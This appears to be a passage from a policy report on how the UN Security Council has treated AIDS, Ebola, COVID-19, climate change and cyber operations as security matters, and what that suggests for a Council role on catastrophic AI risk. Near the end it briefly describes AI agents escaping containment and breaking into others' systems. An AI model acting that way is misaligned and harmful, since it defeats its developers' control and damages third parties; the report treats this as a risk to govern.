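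Gore called AIDS "a global aggressor", which made it sound like the kind of enemy the Council was used to. He also announced that the White House had asked Congress for $150 million for vaccine research and prevention in Africa, according to CBS News' *Gore Pledges Africa AIDS Aid* (2000). Peter Piot, who ran UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on the disease, thought $1 billion to $3 billion a year was needed. He pointed out that the world had just found hundreds of billions of dollars to deal with the Y2K computer bug.

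Several speakers welcomed the debate but weren't sure what the Council should do next. Namibia's health minister said that AIDS was outside the Council's purview, and that the Council could help most by ending wars, which would free money for health care. Brazil wanted the debate to raise awareness without letting the Council take over other bodies' work. But Nigeria wanted the Council to treat AIDS as a security issue within its competence. The Dutch ambassador suggested starting with soldiers, because they spread the virus as they moved and governments could give them orders.

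A letter dated 31 January 2000 shows that the Security Council's president sent the record of the meeting to the Economic and Social Council, the UN body that deals with development. Most of the work on AIDS lay outside the Security Council.

### Resolution 1308 and its reluctant supporters

The Council adopted *Resolution 1308* unanimously on 17 July 2000. In the preamble, which explains its reasons, the Council stressed that the AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". This is weaker than finding a threat to the peace. The numbered paragraphs that follow place no duty on any state and deal almost entirely with peacekeepers. The Council asked the Secretary-General to train them in preventing HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, before and during their missions. It encouraged governments to offer education, treatment, and voluntary and confidential tests to the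 personnel they send.

Rushton (2009), in *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System*, describes how little enthusiasm lay behind the unanimous vote. Russia and China did not speak at either the January or the July meeting. France at first doubted that AIDS fell within the Council's remit. Britain supported the resolution in public, but four days before the vote its foreign ministry cabled its diplomats that the text "does not obviously fall within the Security Council's competence". It nevertheless told them to keep supporting the Americans while shortening the text.

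Many of the countries that supply peacekeepers also seem to have opposed the resolution. In the last two days of talks, negotiators replaced a clause in which the Council would have decided "to remain actively seized of the matter" with an expression of keen interest in more discussion elsewhere.

Rushton concludes that members may have voted for the resolution without accepting that AIDS was a security threat. He thinks it almost inconceivable that a permanent member would have accepted the political damage of vetoing a text on such a human tragedy. Sponsors of an AI resolution cannot rely on similar embarrassment to deter a veto, because the United States openly rejects global rules on AI.

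### What Resolution 1308 changed

The UN did train many more peacekeepers. The share of those in the field who had received HIV training on arrival rose from 11 per cent in 2005 to 55 per cent by the end of 2010, according to UNAIDS's *On the Front Line* (2011). This increase took considerable effort, because the total number of peacekeepers grew from about 70,000 to nearly 100,000 over the same period. Still, ten years after the resolution, nearly half had not had the training.

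It is much harder to tell whether the training prevented infections. UNAIDS found that peacekeepers and other uniformed personnel knew more about HIV, but that the effects on risky behaviour were very difficult to assess and condom use was still inconsistent. There was also no good baseline. *U.N. Peacekeeping*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that the number of peacekeepers with HIV was unknown. The UN opposed compulsory tests, and the countries that sent troops either did not test them or did not share the results.

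Governments also felt free to ignore the Council's wording. It had encouraged voluntary HIV tests, but many countries that send troops had compulsory ones. Only 11 of the 34 countries in the UNAIDS review deployed soldiers they knew to have HIV.

Some of the claims that had brought AIDS to the Council turned out to be wrong or very hard to support. In 1998 UNAIDS had estimated that rates of sexually transmitted disease were generally two to five times higher among soldiers than among civilians. People repeated this as a fact about HIV, but the 2011 review found that HIV rates in most armed forces were similar to those in the general population. A 2005 report by Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins, also commissioned by UNAIDS, found that writers had copied alarming figures from one another without checking them. The larger fear was that states would collapse, but *HIV/AIDS, conflict and security in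 Africa* found little evidence that HIV threatened the security of states in the traditional sense.

Annan was right about the deaths, but the step in his argument from mass death to political breakdown was weak. The Council met on AIDS in 2001, 2003 and 2005 but not in 2007, and Rushton reports that the findings of Barnett and Prins seem to have contributed directly to this. The Council returned to AIDS in June 2011 with Resolution 1983. According to the United Nations, Russia said then that the Council added real value only in peacekeeping and post-conflict situations. Governments that want the Council to keep meeting on AI therefore have a practical reason not to exaggerate, since their opponents will remember any prediction that fails.

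The effect on funding is disputed. Feldbaum, Lee and Patel (2006), in *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS*, credit the security argument with bringing AIDS to the highest levels of politics and increasing commitment and funding. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* also links the disease's rise among aid priorities to the language of security.

It is harder to show that the Council's own action made the difference. The largest American programme, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, responded partly to security concerns, but the United States already held those concerns when it brought AIDS to the Council. The Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, grew out of a General Assembly session in 2001. Rushton finds no major new funding that resulted directly from the Council's action. The Council may still have helped by making the disease harder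 for presidents and finance ministers to overlook, though nobody can measure that.

A link between the security argument and funding is easiest to see in spending on programmes for soldiers. With American support, armed forces in more than 80 countries set up AIDS programmes. In 2010 the Global Fund approved $58.8 million for uniformed services in 15 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean.

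### Ebola: 20 days from request to resolution

Health authorities confirmed an outbreak of Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, and it spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 29 August the presidents of the three countries wrote to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asking for a coordinated international response. The Council adopted Resolution 2177 on 18 September. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) gives the full text and an account of the meeting. Ban told members that cases were doubling every three weeks. Jackson Niamah of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said by video from Liberia's capital that people were sitting at the gates of the charity's treatment centres, begging for their lives.

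In Resolution 2177 the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". This wording follows Article 39 of the Charter, and the Council had avoided it in its resolution on AIDS. But the Ebola resolution did not invoke Chapter VII, and it imposed no binding measures, addressing states with verbs such as "encourages", "urges" and "calls on".

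The finding also concerned the extent of this outbreak, not Ebola in general, so a smaller outbreak would not automatically count as a threat to the peace. A future Council could likewise find that the scale of one AI incident threatened the peace without ruling on AI as a whole. Governments that see AI mainly as a source of growth would find that easier to accept.

Ebola was also linked fairly directly to peace. Liberia and Sierra Leone had both recently come through civil wars, and UN peacekeepers were still in Liberia. The Council warned that the outbreak could reverse the countries' gains since the wars and lead to unrest.

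The American representative told the meeting that 130 countries had co-sponsored the resolution, while Scrip's *Ebola* gives the number as 134. Either number is about two-thirds of the UN's members, and both sources describe it as the most co-sponsors ever for a Council resolution. The vote was again unanimous, and this time Russia and China both spoke.

The Council asked different things of different states:

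- It encouraged Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone to diagnose and isolate suspected cases quickly, inform the public and coordinate the help they received.
- It called on other countries to lift general travel and border restrictions that isolated the three, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep their routes open.
- It called on states to send field hospitals, trained staff, laboratory services and aircraft, and on everyone involved to arrange medical evacuation for foreign health workers.

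Ban used the meeting to announce the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, the first UN mission to deal with a health emergency. He had decided to create it before the Council voted, and the General Assembly endorsed it the next day. The mission closed in July 2015.

International help did increase. That November the Council adopted a presidential statement recognising progress in scaling up assistance, according to Security Council Report's *S/PRST/2014/24* (2014). But President Obama had announced a large American military deployment two days before the September vote. The resolution probably encouraged governments to do more of what some had already decided to do, though nobody can say how much more.

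The request about travel is a better test because it asked governments to do something many of their voters disliked. Australia was a member of the Council and voted for the resolution, but in late October it stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries. Canada introduced similar restrictions a few days later. Both governments faced pressure at home, and neither broke a legal duty to the Council.

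The emergency mission also had a mixed reputation. In 2015 an independent panel that assessed the response for the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, advised against using a full UN mission in future large health emergencies.

### COVID-19: 100 days to a ceasefire resolution

COVID-19 affected every Council member, but the Council took much longer to agree on a text. The WHO declared the outbreak a pandemic in March 2020, when China held the Council presidency, and the Council did not meet on it that month. On 23 March Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. The Council first discussed the pandemic on 9 April, in a closed video meeting that elected members had requested.

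France and Tunisia drafted a resolution to support the ceasefire. Few governments objected to the idea, but the United States and China argued for weeks about whether the text should mention the WHO. President Trump accused the agency of favouring China and stopped American payments to it in April. China wanted the Council to express support for the WHO. In May diplomats tried a compromise that referred to the UN's specialised health agencies without naming the WHO, but the United States rejected it.

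The Council adopted Resolution 2532 on 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal. All 15 members voted for the text, which did not mention the WHO. By then, countries had recorded more than half a million deaths from COVID-19.

The Council considered the extent of the COVID-19 pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security. This phrase comes from the part of the Charter on settling disputes peacefully, and it is weaker than the finding on Ebola. COVID-19 had already killed far more people than the entire West African Ebola outbreak, so the strength of the wording evidently did not depend on the number of deaths.

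In another respect, Resolution 2532 was stronger. The Council demanded an immediate end to fighting in all conflicts on its agenda and called on the parties to observe a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It exempted military operations against Islamic State, Al-Qaida and other groups it had listed as terrorists.

The delay damaged this plan. Several armed groups had announced temporary truces after Guterres's appeal, including the National Liberation Army in Colombia, whose truce lasted only through April. In July the group offered a 90-day ceasefire in response to the resolution, but Colombia's president rejected it. Most other wars went on as before. A Council decision in early April might have persuaded some governments and armed groups to extend the first truces, but it probably would not have ended any of the larger wars.

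### What made the Council quick

The Council adopted Resolution 2177 on Ebola 20 days after the three presidents' letter, but took more than six months after Gore's meeting to adopt Resolution 1308 on AIDS. By September 2014 the Ebola outbreak was plainly out of control, and the governments of the affected countries had asked for help. AIDS killed many more people, but over years, and African governments disagreed about whether the Council was the right place to deal with it.

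COVID-19 was at least as visible an emergency as Ebola, but the first known cases were in China, and the American government wanted the world to hold China responsible. In 2014, Sierra Leone's foreign minister could say that Ebola "was not the making of any of our countries", and no permanent member had reason to disagree. The Council seems to act quickly on a danger that no enemy poses when the emergency is visible, the affected states want help and no permanent member expects to be blamed.

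Three cases are too few to prove this. Resolution 2177 was also easy to support because it wasn't binding, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Resolution 1308 wasn't binding either and still met months of resistance.

An AI emergency would probably look more like COVID-19 than Ebola in this respect. The system would most likely come from an American or Chinese company, whose government would expect other countries to blame it. A resolution's sponsors could try to avoid this by describing the extent of the harm without naming the developer or its country. They would also need an affected state that knew what was happening early enough to ask for help. Australia, for example, learned of a breach months after it happened.

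### Objections to treating disease as a security matter

Feldbaum and colleagues accept that the security argument brought attention and money to AIDS, but see several dangers in it. Money may go to countries that matter to powerful governments rather than those with the most cases. Armies may classify their infection figures, which makes it harder to run prevention programmes for soldiers and the civilians they meet. States may repress sex workers, people who inject drugs and ethnic minorities in separatist regions if they see these groups as a security problem.

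A government can also use the argument to exclude people. In 2001 Eritrea demanded that the Council keep soldiers with HIV out of the peacekeeping force on its border with Ethiopia. The demand failed, but it shows how concern for peacekeepers' health could become a reason to reject those with HIV.

*Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* makes a more basic criticism, that nobody knows exactly what "security" means when officials apply it to health. It can mean protecting people from disease, protecting trade, or preventing terrorism and the spread of biological weapons, so governments that agree to promote "health security" may be agreeing to different things. The same could easily happen with AI, where one government may want to protect people from dangerous systems while another wants to protect its companies' lead.

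Defenders of the approach reply that health problems are often neglected without it. The political scientist Dennis Altman, whom Rushton quotes, argued that an issue defined as a health problem belongs to a single ministry, often one with little influence, and that linking it to security moves it up the whole government's agenda. Feldbaum and colleagues thought this could work if health experts insisted on keeping their own principles, especially respect for human rights.

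Resolution 2177 gives this reply some support. The critics feared that a security approach would lead to closed borders and stigma, but the Council used its authority to ask for open borders and more doctors. It could do so partly because the WHO had already published a plan for fighting the outbreak, and because the International Health Regulations, which the Council told states to respect, already required governments to report dangerous outbreaks. No comparable treaty requires governments to report AI incidents. If governments treated such incidents as military secrets, as some did with soldiers' HIV figures, scientists could lose the evidence they need to study them.

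## Climate change and cyber operations, debated without a general resolution

The Council has adopted general resolutions on AIDS and COVID-19. It has none on climate change, which it first debated in 2007, or on cyber operations, the use of computers to spy on, disrupt or damage other computer systems. Members keep holding meetings on both subjects and have added wording on them to texts about particular countries or terrorism. The Council could easily treat AI the same way, discussing it repeatedly without adopting a general resolution.

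### The 2007 debate and the complaint of encroachment

The United Kingdom called the first climate debate for 17 April 2007, during its presidency. In the letter accompanying the United Kingdom's concept paper, *Energy, Security and Climate* (2007), the British ambassador promised that the debate would have no formal outcome. More than 50 delegations spoke, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007).

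Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting. She called climate change a threat multiplier, something that makes existing causes of conflict worse. Drought and crop failure, for example, could increase competition for food and water. She expected objections to the venue. She had led Britain's climate negotiations for five years and, according to the Security Council record, called herself "the last person who would wish to undermine" that work.

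Pakistan still objected, speaking for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, and for China. Its representative said the Council's "ever-increasing encroachment" on the work of other UN bodies compromised the rights of the wider membership. He argued that energy and climate belonged to the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and the UN's climate convention. In those forums every state can take part, or at least stand for election, on equal terms, whereas the Council gives a veto to five countries, including some of the largest emitters.

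Money and blame also mattered. South Africa and China insisted on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that rich countries, which caused most of the warming, should do more to address it. The principle is part of the climate convention but not of the Council's work, so developing countries had reason to fear that the Council would give it less weight.

The Group of 77 put on record that the debate set no precedent. China wanted members to treat it as an exception, with no outcome document and no follow-up. South Africa hoped it would not put climate on the Council's agenda, and Russia said the Council should deal only with matters directly under its mandate.

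Some of the most exposed countries disagreed. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said that climate change threatened small islands no less than guns and bombs threatened large nations, and wanted the Council to keep the subject under continuous review. Congo shared the bloc's concern about who should do what, but wanted the Council to sound the alarm and leave the details to others. Singapore did not want the Council to play a key role, but thought it was hard to deny that the Council had "some sort of a role".

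The Netherlands cited the AIDS debates as evidence that the Council could usefully look beyond current wars. Those debates had already set the kind of precedent that the Group of 77 was trying to prevent. The Dutch minister also repeated an estimate of 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, which researchers later criticised heavily.

### Small agreements on climate

Germany held another debate in July 2011, and after difficult talks members agreed on a presidential statement. In it the Council expressed concern that the possible effects of climate change might, in the long run, aggravate some existing threats to peace. It also asked the Secretary-General to cover climate change in his reports where it was driving a conflict. This cautious statement is still the Council's only agreed text on climate and security in general.

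Members agreed more easily about particular places. In March 2017 they adopted Resolution 2349 on the Lake Chad Basin, where the armed group Boko Haram was fighting several governments. In it, they recognised climate change as one of the causes of instability there. Other resolutions mentioned the effects of warming in various African countries and Iraq, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*.

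In 2018 the UN's political affairs department, development programme and environment programme set up the Climate Security Mechanism, a small joint office that helps missions and envoys analyse how droughts or floods affect the conflicts they deal with. In 2020 the UN mission in Somalia got an environmental security adviser, similar to the environmental adviser Switzerland had proposed for the Council itself in 2007. According to *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (Kyed and Chambers, 2026), climate security now features in 11 missions.

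It is hard to tell how much this has done for peace, because nobody can count the fights prevented when an adviser warns that a drought will push herders onto farmers' land. The Council did not create the Climate Security Mechanism, and UN departments might have started it without any Council debates. But a head of mission whose mandate includes climate can justify hiring someone to work on it, which would probably be difficult otherwise.

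Elected members have also found a way to keep climate change under discussion after their two-year terms end. Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates launched a set of joint pledges in 2023, and other members signed up that year and the next (UN Security Council, 2024). Signatories promise, among other things, to try to include climate wording in the Council's texts. France, the United Kingdom and the United States joined in 2023.

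### The veto of December 2021

Germany prepared a general resolution on climate and security in 2020 but did not put it to a vote because the first Trump administration opposed it. President Biden reversed the American position the following year, and Ireland and Niger tried again.

Their draft was modest. According to the Third World Network, a development organisation, the draft called for the Secretary-General to report within two years on the security effects of climate change in places already on the Council's agenda, cover these effects in his regular reports, and make climate risk "a central component" of UN conflict-prevention strategies. UN officials would have done almost all the work, and no country would have had to cut its emissions.

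On 13 December 2021, 12 members voted for the draft, India and Russia voted against it and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed, although 113 states had co-sponsored it (Security Council Report, *S/2021/990*, 2021). Neither China nor Russia had announced how it would vote, and Security Council Report (2022) describes considerable suspense in the chamber, even though Russia seems to have warned privately that it would use its veto.

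The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* reports that the three countries that did not support the resolution gave different reasons. India's reasons were closest to the complaint of 2007. Its ambassador said that the sponsors appeared to want to avoid their responsibilities in the proper forum, and that developed countries should provide $1 trillion in climate finance. He objected to giving the subject to a body that does not work by consensus or reflect developing countries' interests.

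Russia argued that the draft would distract from the real causes of conflict in particular countries. Its ambassador, Nebenzia, said that giving political officials a mandate to draw conclusions about climate would be a "ticking time bomb". He also pointed out that 80 UN members had not co-sponsored the text, and he offered an alternative limited to the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara.

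China accepted that climate change could affect peace but called the connection complex. It thought food shortages and unfair distribution of resources were more likely to lead to conflict. It also complained that the draft did not address emission cuts or help for developing countries, and so could give rich countries an excuse to avoid their commitments. It preferred to continue case by case.

Climate change rarely starts a war on its own, so Russia had a point about causes. But the sponsors claimed only that it made conflicts worse, an idea Russia had accepted in the 2011 statement. Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not one on climate. A likely answer is that in the COVID-19 resolution the Council asked for a ceasefire during an emergency, while the climate draft would have given the UN a permanent task.

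Some members that voted for the draft also had doubts. Kenya did not co-sponsor it because it saw profound risks in adopting such a text without broad agreement. Its ambassador noted that at the Glasgow climate talks the month before, some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed a retreat from rich countries' commitments.

The NUPI commentary *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, also published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the draft's main purpose as symbolic, the veto as predictable and the two sides as largely talking past each other. Ireland said it had consulted for months, while Russia said the sponsors would not listen. Only days before the veto, Russia had accepted a decision on climate cooperation at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which works by consensus. Russia could evidently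 accept the subject in a forum whose decisions carried less weight.

The United States has since changed sides again. According to the United Nations, the US representative told a Council meeting in November 2025 that the UN should go "back to basics", which for the Council meant work directly related to peace and security. He also complained that one permanent member, evidently China, produced more than 26 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. China repeated that the Council could consider climate case by case in conflicts already on its agenda. Kyed and Chambers list the American withdrawal from climate commitments and funding cuts among the new strains on this work.

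The United States opposed a general text in 2020 and supported one in 2021, but Russia was unwilling that year, and by 2025 the United States had lost interest. Governments that wait for a friendlier American administration before proposing a text on AI could likewise find that by then another permanent member objects.

### Cyber operations reach the Council

The Council took up cyber operations much more quietly. Spain and Senegal organised its first meeting on the subject in November 2016, using the informal Arria format, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). By the end of 2025 members had held 23 thematic meetings on technology of all kinds, nearly two-thirds of them informal.

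Estonia, which had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, did the most to get the Council to discuss the subject openly. In March 2020 it joined the United Kingdom and the United States in raising a cyberattack on courts, government offices and media outlets in Georgia. The discussion was closed because some members had reservations about an open meeting. Afterwards the three countries told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied it, and the Council did nothing further.

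On 29 June 2021 Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, chaired the first high-level open debate on cyber operations, by video because of the pandemic. The statements appear in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021). Ireland described a very damaging ransomware attack on its public health service the month before. The United States listed similar attacks on a food company and a fuel pipeline. Most speakers, though, repeated positions they had taken in the General Assembly.

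Estonia then consulted the other members on a draft presidential statement that expressed concern about malicious cyber activity, noted that existing international law applied to it and praised the General Assembly's work. Members generally supported these aims, but Estonia gave up after they disagreed over the wording on international law and some feared that a Council text would interfere with the Assembly's discussions.

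South Korea held the next open debate on 20 June 2024, with almost 70 speakers, according to the United Nations' *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet, Speakers Tell Security Council*. Its foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, proposed that the Council ask for regular reports on cyber threats, consider those threats in its existing work, and meet when malicious activity occurred. He also delivered the Republic of Korea's *Joint Statement on the Use of Information and Communications Technology* (2024) on behalf of 63 states.

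Cho had a better argument for involving the Council than Estonia did three years earlier, because North Korea was using cyber operations to get around the Council's own sanctions. UN experts were investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks, worth about $3 billion, on cryptocurrency companies, according to Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity* (2024). The proceeds reportedly helped pay for the country's weapons programmes. The Council had already found that North Korea's weapons threatened the peace, so members did not have to decide whether cyber operations in general did. Even so, the debate produced no Council text.

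At later meetings, members discussed more specific subjects, such as commercial spyware and ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. In September 2024 they held an emergency meeting after thousands of communication devices exploded in Lebanon, killing civilians and injuring many more people. Lebanon described this as a cyberattack. Russia normally objects to the Council discussing such subjects, but it took part and encouraged Lebanon to use a UN directory of national contact points to clarify what had happened.

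### Why no general text on cyber followed

The permanent members carry out the kind of cyber operations that a general resolution would address, and a government that relies on secret operations has little reason to want the Council to define which ones are unlawful. Britain's minister told the Council in 2021 that "it is no secret that States are developing cyberoperations", adding that the United Kingdom was one of them and would use such operations within the law. Georgia's supporters blamed Russia for the 2019 attack, and Iran says Israel, with American support, was responsible for Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities.

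The disagreement over international law is serious because it affects when a state may use force. All five permanent members accept that the UN Charter applies to cyber operations. But France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that an operation with effects like those of a bomb could count as an armed attack, according to Security Council Report. An operation that caused a nuclear meltdown or opened a dam above a town might meet that test. The victim state could then use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter.

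China wants states to handle this question "with prudence", and Russia says states have not agreed on when malicious activity amounts to an armed attack. In 2021 Nebenzia accused some countries of distorting earlier agreements to justify sanctions and the possible use of force. Russia could therefore see a sentence in a Council text confirming that international law applies as support for the Western reading, which probably explains why this seemingly harmless phrase caused difficulty for Estonia.

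Attribution, or identifying who is responsible for an attack, causes further disputes. Attackers can attack through other people's computers or leave false clues. Even when investigators find the machine used, they may not know who gave the order. Stéphane Duguin of the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss organisation that helps victims of cyberattacks, told the 2024 debate, "There cannot be de-escalation without attribution." Russia replied that the West accused "inconvenient countries" and that attribution required complete proof. Both positions are reasonable in principle, but a state can always reject the proof as incomplete.

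Governments have become cautious as a result. Albania wrote to the Council in 2022 that it had broken off relations with Iran over a major cyberattack, and Iran denied responsibility. Many other states have sent similar letters, but few have asked the Council to find a threat to the peace, or even to meet about the attack.

Finally, opponents could point to an older process in the General Assembly, which Russia had started with a resolution in 1998. Six groups of government experts worked on the subject between 2004 and 2021, and a working group open to all UN members began in 2019. These groups produced 11 voluntary norms, such as not deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure. In July 2025 states agreed to create a permanent body to continue this work. It includes all 193 UN members and was due to hold its first session on 30 and 31 March 2026, according to interface's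 *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*.

In 2024 Russia's representative said that moving the subject to the Council "automatically excludes all States who are not on the organ". Egypt warned the Council against acting as "a legislative body", and Brazil also preferred the General Assembly. The argument suits Russia, which has more influence over the Assembly process it designed and can reject accusations there without using its veto. It is still a good argument, because the Assembly had agreed on norms that the Council almost certainly could not have agreed on. South Korea answered that the two bodies already share work on small arms and terrorism.

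### How AI compares

AI resembles each of these subjects in some respects. The table covers only loss of control, because a text on the misuse of AI for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction could build on existing resolutions.

| | Climate change | Cyber operations | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Large emitters, through ordinary economic activity | States and criminals, on purpose and often in secret | AI developers, mostly American and Chinese, without intending it |
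| Who would be bound | Mainly UN officials, under the 2021 draft | Military and intelligence services | AI companies, through their governments |
| Which rival forum exists | A climate convention that nearly every state joined | A permanent body of all UN members | The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |

If developers lose control of an AI agent, responsibility could be even harder to establish than it is for a cyberattack. To the victim, an agent that has escaped from a laboratory looks much like a hacker. A government that found one in its defence ministry's computers might take it for another state's operation, and the developer's government might be unable to prove otherwise. States could also blame a runaway agent for their own spying. Few companies can build the most capable systems, and their records could show what an agent did, but outsiders depend on the company to check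 those records and disclose what it finds.

The permanent members have more of a common interest on AI than on cyber operations, which serve their purposes. No government gains when its own companies lose control of an AI system. But governments expect to gain from building such systems quickly, and the limits that might prevent an accident could slow them down. A sponsor might try to avoid this conflict by asking only for reports from the Secretary-General. The 2021 climate draft did little more than that and Russia still vetoed it, so a weak text on AI might be vetoed too.

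Supporters of a Council role on AI are, for now, in a better position on the question of rival forums. Opponents of the climate draft could point to a convention dating from 1992, with its own negotiations and regular conferences. Governments still use that process, and nearly 100 of them signalled at a UN summit in September 2025 that they would complete or carry out their climate targets, according to Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The General Assembly had worked on cyber operations for more than 20 years when Estonia drafted its statement. The UN's AI bodies are much newer, so it is harder to argue that a Council text would disrupt what they have achieved. That advantage will shrink if those bodies start to produce results.

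Climate change made most of its progress in the Council through resolutions on particular countries, a route that AI also lacks. Members could add a sentence about drought to a resolution on Somalia because the Council already had a mission there and regularly renewed its mandate. The most capable AI systems are in the United States and China, where the Council has no missions.

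## Arguments for and against treating catastrophic AI risk as a Council matter

Governments and scholars often treat three claims about the Council's role in AI as one: that it may discuss catastrophic AI risk, that it should declare the risk a threat to the peace, and that it should impose duties on states to reduce it. A government can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Kratsios spoke at two Council meetings on AI while rejecting global rules, and in Resolution 2177 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak a threat without imposing any duties.

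An argument about whether the Council should legislate on catastrophic AI risk may not apply to whether it should discuss it, and vice versa. Russia's complaint that Western states are overrepresented is a good reason not to let 15 governments write rules for everyone, but a much weaker reason not to hold a meeting. The fact that AI could endanger every country is a good reason for the Council to discuss it, but doesn't show that the Council should legislate.

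| Argument | Discussing the risk | Declaring a threat | Imposing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state can contain the danger alone | Supports it | Some support | Supports duties that every state must carry out |
| The Council can bind every state quickly | No bearing | No bearing | Main argument in favour |
| The two leading AI powers are permanent members | Supports it | Helps only if both agree | Helps only if both agree |
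| The Council has read Article 39 broadly | Not needed | Removes most legal doubt | Removes some legal doubt |
| The veto protects the states that build frontier AI | No bearing | One veto blocks it | Main practical obstacle |
| The Council is unrepresentative | Weak objection | Moderate objection | Strong objection |
| Security language may feed a race or justify control by a few | Weak objection | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
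| The risk is disputed or vague | A reason to discuss it | Moderate objection | Strong objection to vague duties |
| Companies and unclear responsibility fit the Council badly | Weak objection | Weak objection | Strong against punishment, weak against prevention |
| National rules suffice | Weak objection | Weak objection | Strong objection if such rules exist |

The Council's legal right to discuss AI is fairly secure. Security Council Report describes the UN Charter as technology-neutral because its rules on peace and security concern effects rather than the means that cause them. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the rules on the use of force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". The Stimson Center takes it as settled that AI affects international security and asks how the Council can respond. Declaring a threat to the peace is a bigger step that depends on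 how one reads Article 39.

### How broadly the Council can read Article 39

The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", and Security Council Report calls the Council's findings under Article 39 political rather than strictly legal, which gives members wide discretion to decide what counts as a threat. The main judicial authority for this view is a 1995 ruling in the case of Duško Tadić at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY).

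The Council had created the tribunal in 1993 under Chapter VII. Tadić's lawyers argued that the Council had no power to do so. They said that a court of this kind needed a treaty or an amendment to the Charter, and that the General Assembly, which represents all members, had played no part. They also denied that any emergency justified the Council's action.

In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction*, the appeal judges held that they could examine whether the Council had created their court lawfully, and they upheld its creation. They did not claim a general power to review the Council's decisions, and they noted that the International Court of Justice had disclaimed such a power in 1971. They found that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39 but must act within the Charter's purposes and principles. They wrote that an act of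 aggression lends itself to a legal test, while a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept".

The ruling offers only limited support for a finding that AI threatens the peace, because the judges expressly declined to say where the Council's discretion ends. They did not need to, since a war was already under way in the former Yugoslavia and Tadić had dropped this part of the challenge on appeal. The decision does not establish that a danger unconnected with armed conflict can be a threat to the peace.

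The Tadić judges' method may be more useful than their conclusion. To show that a civil war can count as a threat, they relied on the Council's practice in Congo, Liberia and Somalia, and on UN members' common understanding of it. By the same method, the meaning of "threat" can widen as the Council makes new kinds of finding and other states accept them. The Ebola finding is therefore better legal support for an AI finding than the Tadić ruling is. For the same reason, a finding that many governments reject would be a poor precedent, even if the Council adopted it.

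### What the leaders agreed in 1992

Supporters of a broad reading also cite the Security Council's first meeting of heads of state and government, on 31 January 1992. The Cold War had just ended and a coalition acting with the Council's authority had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, so the leaders were unusually optimistic about what the Council could do. John Major chaired the meeting, and George Bush, Boris Yeltsin, François Mitterrand and China's premier, Li Peng, took part.

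The leaders said in their joint statement that the absence of war does not in itself ensure peace. They added that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological causes of instability "have become threats to peace and security". Taken alone, this sentence would support Council action on almost anything that could destabilise a country.

The next sentence, however, gives the work of solving these problems to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies". A government that wants AI kept in the General Assembly can therefore quote the same paragraph as one that wants it in the Council. The leaders also made only a general remark about the state of the world and did not formally determine a threat to the peace under Article 39.

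A less famous passage of the statement is more relevant to AI. The leaders declared that the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace and security, and committed themselves to preventing the spread of technology for researching or producing such weapons. An AI model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is arguably such technology. The passage also identified a general danger as a threat, 12 years before the Council made a similar finding in Resolution 1540. It supports France's argument about dual-use expertise but does not directly address loss of control.

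### Whether a danger that has not happened can be a threat

Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system in a way that caused a catastrophe, but the wording of the Charter suggests that the Council need not wait for something closer to that before acting. Article 39 lists threats to the peace separately from breaches of it, which would make little sense if a threat had to involve harm already done. Article 1 also makes it a purpose of the UN to prevent threats as well as remove them.

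The Council's practice supports the same conclusion. When it adopted Resolution 1540, no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon, and none has since. But members knew that nuclear weapons worked, that a private network had traded in the equipment to make them and that a cult had used nerve gas. With Ebola, the Council acted on a forecast that an existing outbreak would get worse. In both cases, members could reason from known facts to the harm they feared in a few steps.

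More would have to happen for loss of control to become a catastrophe. The agents in the summer of 2026 escaped containment and broke into other people's systems, but a catastrophe would require much more capable agents that nobody manages to stop. Security Council Report gives the best reason not to wait: the dangers of a new technology may become clear only after it is widely deployed, when they are harder to contain. If the Council insisted on the kind of evidence it had for Ebola, it might get that evidence too late.

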